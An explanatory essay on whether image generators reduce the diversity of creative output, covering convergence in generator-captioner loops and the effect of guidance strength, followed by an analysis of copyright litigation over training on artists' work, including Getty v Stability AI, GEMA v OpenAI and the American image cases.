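Pictures may be very alike even if viewers rate each one as original. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the novelty of a single work from the diversity of a population of works. In Chen's example with training points at −1 and +1, a generator that produced only values between 0.49 and 0.51 would never copy a training point, but its outputs would be almost identical.

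Something similar happens when people write with AI. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers found these stories more creative, but the stories were also more similar to each other. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that diversity falls further as more people work with the same AI agent.

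In *Expertise elevates AI usage*, Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025) gave the same image generator, SDXL Turbo, to 50 professional artists, 49 laypeople and GPT-4o. Each saw a picture and wrote a prompt for another that was "as different as possible", but the prompt had to begin with some of the words used to make the original. A program then measured how similar the two pictures were, with 1 meaning identical.

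On average, the artists' pictures were 0.02 less similar to the originals than the laypeople's, and GPT-4o's were 0.05 less similar than the artists'. However, artists made the individual pictures that differed most from the originals, and GPT-4o's pictures were less varied as a group. GPT-4o had no memory of its earlier attempts, which may have made it more likely to repeat a strategy.

No human rated these pictures, so the result shows how different they were, not how good. Nonsense prompts alone don't explain high scores, since when Eisenmann and colleagues tried prompts made of random words, the pictures differed less from the originals, on average, than the real participants' pictures did. Everyone used the same generator, so GPT-4o's pictures must have been less varied because of its prompts.

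### Chains of pictures and descriptions

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) removed people from the process. SDXL made a picture from a prompt, a model called LLaVA described the picture in up to 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. They ran 700 chains of 100 rounds each, using 100 deliberately varied starting prompts and seven settings for the randomness of LLaVA's descriptions.

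One chain started with a prime minister reading strategy documents and ended with a luxurious red room. The final descriptions from all the chains fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors. Hintze and colleagues call the results "visual elevator music".

The number 12 is approximate, because the same method produced about 15 to 20 groups when applied to each randomness setting separately. Some groups were broad, such as natural landscapes and animals. Still, the starting prompts had much more varied subjects than the final pictures.

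Hintze and colleagues then tried every combination of four image generators and four describing models. The choice of describing model explained 13.6 per cent of the variation in how much the descriptions changed between rounds, and the choice of generator only 0.2 per cent. This suggests that language had more influence than denoising. But these figures measure only the size of the changes, so they can't explain why so many chains ended with lighthouses or cathedrals. The instruction to describe each picture in "vivid, artistic terms" may have favoured dramatic scenes.

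Similarly, when people retell a story from memory, one after another, it gradually becomes more like the stories they already know. Convergence in a chain is therefore weak evidence that machines are less creative than people.

Some models repeat themselves even without a chain. In *ACVA-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 repeatedly used rings and hearts for "marriage", and open arms or released birds for "freedom", though there were only three pictures of each concept. In an informal trial described in *When AI Refuses to Dream* (2026), Gonzalez gave Gemini 3 Pro Image seven random numbers, and it put all seven on old metal objects such as door plates and keys. Stable Diffusion 3.5 ignored its random inputs and made photographs of unrelated subjects, including a container ship and a golden robotic bee. Gonzalez suspects that the newer models try to interpret a prompt before they make any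 pixels.

### Artists who adopt generators

In *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025) studied 31,076 people who posted digital art on one platform between August 2021 and December 2023. They compared artists who adopted generators with similar artists who didn't. For each group, they represented the subjects of its works as points in a mathematical space and counted the works at the outer edge, which they treated as the most novel.

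After the generator Midjourney came out, adopters made on average 2.2 per cent more of these edge works than the other artists. But when the researchers adjusted for the adopters' higher output, adopters made 2.1 per cent fewer. Adopters found more new subjects because they made more pictures, but each picture was less likely to be one of the most novel.

The new subjects also came from more people. Before the generators came out, the most prolific tenth of adopters made nearly 35 per cent of their group's edge works. By the end of 2023, their share had fallen to about 23 per cent. The equivalent share among the other artists stayed above 30 per cent.

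This is evidence of more variety in subject matter overall, but Zhou, Lee and Gu deliberately left out visual style. Their method also misses valuable combinations of familiar subjects, because those fall inside the edge of the existing range. The platform caters to hobbyists, and artists chose whether to adopt AI, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result.

### Would interpolation make pictures alike?

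guillermopower thinks interpolation explains why works in the same tradition resemble each other. The newsletter gives the example of European and Japanese video games, which looked so different because their designers drew on different influences. But this is really an explanation based on shared examples. Designers who copied the same few games exactly would also make similar ones.

Chen's mechanism gives little reason to expect a few recurring motifs. The exact score's outputs are as varied as the training set, and smoothing changes only a small share of them in the range that Chen's theorem covers. Much stronger smoothing made Zhou, Zhang and Wright's celebrity faces more alike, but it also blurred them. The chains, by contrast, ended with polished scenes that resembled stock photographs.

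Guidance, which strengthens the effect of a prompt, is a more likely cause. Suppose each picture is a single number, and all the training pictures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. Those that match the prompt follow a bell curve with the same centre and a standard deviation of 1. Solving the probability flow equation with the guided score, starting from a very high noise level, gives outputs with a standard deviation of

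(1/2)^(g − 1)

where g is the strength of the guidance. With g = 1, the outputs are as varied as the matching training pictures. With g = 3, their standard deviation is only a quarter as large, even though both scores are exact. Hintze and colleagues used SDXL's default of 7.5 in their main experiment, so guidance may have contributed to the convergence they found.

Later training on human ratings could narrow the results further. If raters consistently prefer warm light or tidy compositions, those features should become more common. None of these experiments compared the same model before and after such training, so they can't separate the effect of that training from the effects of the prompt and the original training pictures.

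## What the mathematics settles about training on artists' work

May's last objection in Creative Bloq would apply even if image generators never produced a copy. He grants that interpolation might be "mathematically real" but adds that "so is the original source material". An artist could accept all of Chen's theorems and still object that a developer used their work without asking or paying.

Copyright law divides this dispute into three questions: whether a particular output copies a protected work, whether the trained model contains copies, and whether the developer was entitled to copy the works for training. Chen's theorems are relevant to the first question, though less than May's opening suggests, and they offer developers little help with the second. They can't answer the third, because they take the training set as given and would be the same whether or not anyone had paid for it.

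### When a new picture still copies

In Chen's two-point example, any point that isn't exactly on a training example counts as new. Copyright, however, covers more than exact copies. In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) ruled for GEMA, a German organisation that manages music rights, in a case about nine song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced with some changes. The court ordered ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, to stop making the lyrics available, even in part or in reworked form.

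A picture of Darth Vader in a pose that appears in no film would be new in Chen's sense, but it could still infringe Disney's copyright in the character. The new points in Chen's formula also tend to lie close to one training example, and a copyright owner would complain about a close resemblance.

In the main English case, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The expert witnesses in the High Court agreed that the generator can produce images distinct from its training examples, images "nearly identical" to one of them, and images derived from one in whole or in part. The judge did not rule on whether any output infringed copyright, because Getty dropped that claim after Stability blocked the prompts behind the disputed images.

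A theorem about how outputs can differ from a training set can't settle a copyright claim, because a court compares one particular output with one particular work. A low average copying rate, like the one researchers measured on CIFAR-10, wouldn't settle it either, since a photographer whose picture comes out of a generator has a complaint however rarely this happens.

Google faces a similar dispute over text. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright in news articles.

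### The collage allegation

In January 2023 a group of artists sued Stability AI, the art platform DeviantArt and Midjourney, which runs an image generator. They later added the AI developer Runway as a defendant. Their complaint in *Andersen v. Stability AI* described Stable Diffusion as a collage tool. May thinks Google's mathematics corrects this idea.

Kamb and Ganguli's patch mosaics give some basis for calling generated pictures collages, but a picture needn't be a collage to infringe copyright. A paper collage can infringe if it includes a recognisable part of someone's photograph, and so can a generated picture that does the same. Conversely, a mosaic that took a few pixels from each of thousands of photographs would probably contain nothing that any one photographer could claim.

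### Is the model itself a copy?

The English and German courts reached opposite results on this question, partly because they had different evidence.

Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights, the adjustable settings that training determines, were an "infringing copy" because making them had required copying its photographs, which would have been unlawful in the UK. It didn't claim that the weights stored any of the photographs. British law forbids a company from importing or distributing an infringing copy in the course of business if it knows, or has reason to believe, that the copy infringes.

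The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, agreed with Getty that an infringing copy can be intangible, such as a file in cloud storage. But she held that it must have contained a copy at some point, if only briefly. In an earlier case, a memory chip had been an infringing copy only while it held the copied data. She rejected Getty's claim because Stable Diffusion's weights had never held any of its photographs.

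Smith accepted evidence from an expert witness, Professor Brox, that diffusion models learn the statistics of patterns and don't store their training data. Brox compared the weights, at 3.44 gigabytes, with one of the collections used in training, at about 220 terabytes. The collection is about 64,000 times larger, so the weights can't hold all of it. They could still hold some of it, since 3.44 gigabytes is enough space for thousands of compressed photographs. According to a technical primer agreed by both sides, a network can learn general patterns and memorise individual pictures at the same time. But Smith found no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of Getty's works.

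GEMA did have evidence of memorisation. When its lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a named song were, it produced recognisable versions of the lyrics without searching the web.

OpenAI showed that a chain of thirteen small tasks could also produce lines from two of the songs. One task asked for the surname of the goalkeeper Manuel Neuer, which is also a form of the German word for "new". The court thought these tasks were nothing like GEMA's plain questions. It also concluded that the lyrics were too long and complex to have appeared by chance.

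LG München I concluded that the model's parameters contained the lyrics in a form that could reproduce them, and that this counted as copying under German and EU law even if the lyrics were spread across the parameters or existed only as probabilities. The judges compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards part of a recording but is still a copy of the music. They considered it unnecessary to decide in detail how memorisation works.

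The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Smith's reasoning seems to leave open what would happen if someone proved that a model had memorised a particular photograph. Memorisation is also easier to prove with text, because anyone can compare two sets of lyrics word by word, whereas the number of copied pictures depends heavily on how similar two pictures must be to count as copies.

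Both cases have gone to appeal. *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, said Getty would ask the Court of Appeal to find Stability liable for copyright infringement at a hearing in 2026. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. The case tracker *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the German case as pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court.

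### What a smoothed score retains

Chen's smoothed score contains its training examples in roughly the sense that mattered in Munich. In the two-point example, someone who had only the formula could recover both points, because they are the two places it pulls nearby points towards. For the amounts of smoothing that Chen's theorem covers, most outputs also land exactly on those points. Smoothing alone therefore doesn't show that a model has kept no copies. Experiments are needed to find out whether an image network has kept any.

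Smith relied on the expert evidence and the agreed primer to explain how Stable Diffusion works, and cited no research on score smoothing or patch mosaics. Such research might matter even less in Munich, where the judges asked whether the model could output the lyrics and did not decide what the mechanism was.

### Permission and payment

Training a generator involves making copies, whether or not the finished model contains any. Stability confirmed to the High Court that copies of every training image were downloaded to cloud storage, and that the processors doing the training made further temporary copies. Smith didn't decide whether this was lawful, because Getty had dropped its claim about training for lack of evidence that the training took place in the UK. Under her ruling, training a model abroad on unlicensed pictures doesn't by itself make the model an infringing copy when someone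 imports it into the UK.

An exception in German copyright law, which follows an EU directive, allows people to copy works for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis that looks for patterns, trends and correlations. Owners can opt out, as GEMA had done, but they have no right to payment for copying the exception covers. LG München I held that the exception can cover copies made to prepare training data, but not lyrics that the model has memorised. GEMA hadn't sued over the preparatory copies, so the court didn't decide whether OpenAI had made them lawfully.

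The developers' argument that models learn only general patterns has legal weight here. The exception exists because extracting information from a work doesn't normally affect the owner's commercial interests, whereas memorising the work does. The court added that if developers can't prevent memorisation, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works. A theory that predicted when an image network memorises its training pictures could therefore become relevant to whether the training was lawful. Chen's theory doesn't make that prediction for real image networks.

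In the United States, developers rely on fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts consider factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt used this defence in October 2026 against EVOX Productions, which had sued over about 104,000 car photographs. They also argued that EVOX had sued too late and that the outputs copied only a photographic "look", according to *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) on PayAuthors, a website that tracks AI copyright cases.

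Fair use is also in dispute in cases about text. In a suit by music publishers over song lyrics, a federal judge called the AI developer Anthropic's arguments "slippery", as Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports. She was concerned that she couldn't get clear answers about which kinds of output were at issue.

### Patterns learned and value taken

Developers can fairly point out that any one picture contributes little. The primer in the Getty case explained that each picture's effect on the weights competes with the effects of the others in its batch, and that training progresses most efficiently when many pictures share a pattern. Much of what the network learns is therefore common to many pictures and owned by nobody, such as the way light falls on a face.

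Artists can accept this and still say that developers took something valuable. The patterns came from their pictures, and developers needed the collection even if they could have left out any single picture. Getty described its photographs as the "lifeblood" of its business and argued that unlicensed use on this scale would threaten the existence of the creative industries.

Getty also sells its own image generator, developed with the chipmaker Nvidia and trained on licensed pictures. If that generator uses diffusion, Chen's explanation of how Stable Diffusion produces new images would apply to it too. The explanation therefore can't be used to tell whether a developer paid for its training pictures. Getty's product shows that licensed training is possible, at least for a company with a vast picture library.

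However, copyright doesn't entitle artists to payment for everything valuable that others learn from their work. LG München I noted that the non-creative information in a work has no copyright protection. May's complaint is partly about fairness, and a developer could win every copyright case and still have treated artists unfairly. Legislators could require payment even for lawful training, which the Munich judges said was under discussion in Germany.

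### The American image cases

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney in California. On 29 September 2026 a magistrate judge approved a procedure for Midjourney to hand over its training data. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that the company must copy all the images and videos used to train versions 4 to 8 of its model into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control. The studios' experts might then be able to compare the model's outputs with its training images, as researchers have done with small public collections.

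Midjourney has demanded in return that the studios reveal their own internal use of AI (Grant, 2026, *Midjourney strikes back*). A magistrate judge ordered the studios to produce some of this information but rejected Midjourney's broader requests as irrelevant or legally protected, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*.

Midjourney has also tried to narrow the case by citing a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limits when internet providers are liable for their customers' infringement. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports the studios' reply that the ruling still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement.

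The artists' case is almost four years old and has no trial date. Their copyright claims against all four companies are still pending, along with claims against Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the main US trade mark law. The judge, William Orrick, will hold a hearing to consider whether the artists can sue on behalf of a larger group and whether he can decide any of the claims without a trial. The hearing is set for 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

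The opening expert reports in the artists' case are due on 8 December 2026 and could cite research on either score smoothing or patch mosaics. The patch theory would probably be more useful to the court because experts could use it to trace parts of a generated picture to particular training pictures, although researchers have tested it only on small images.
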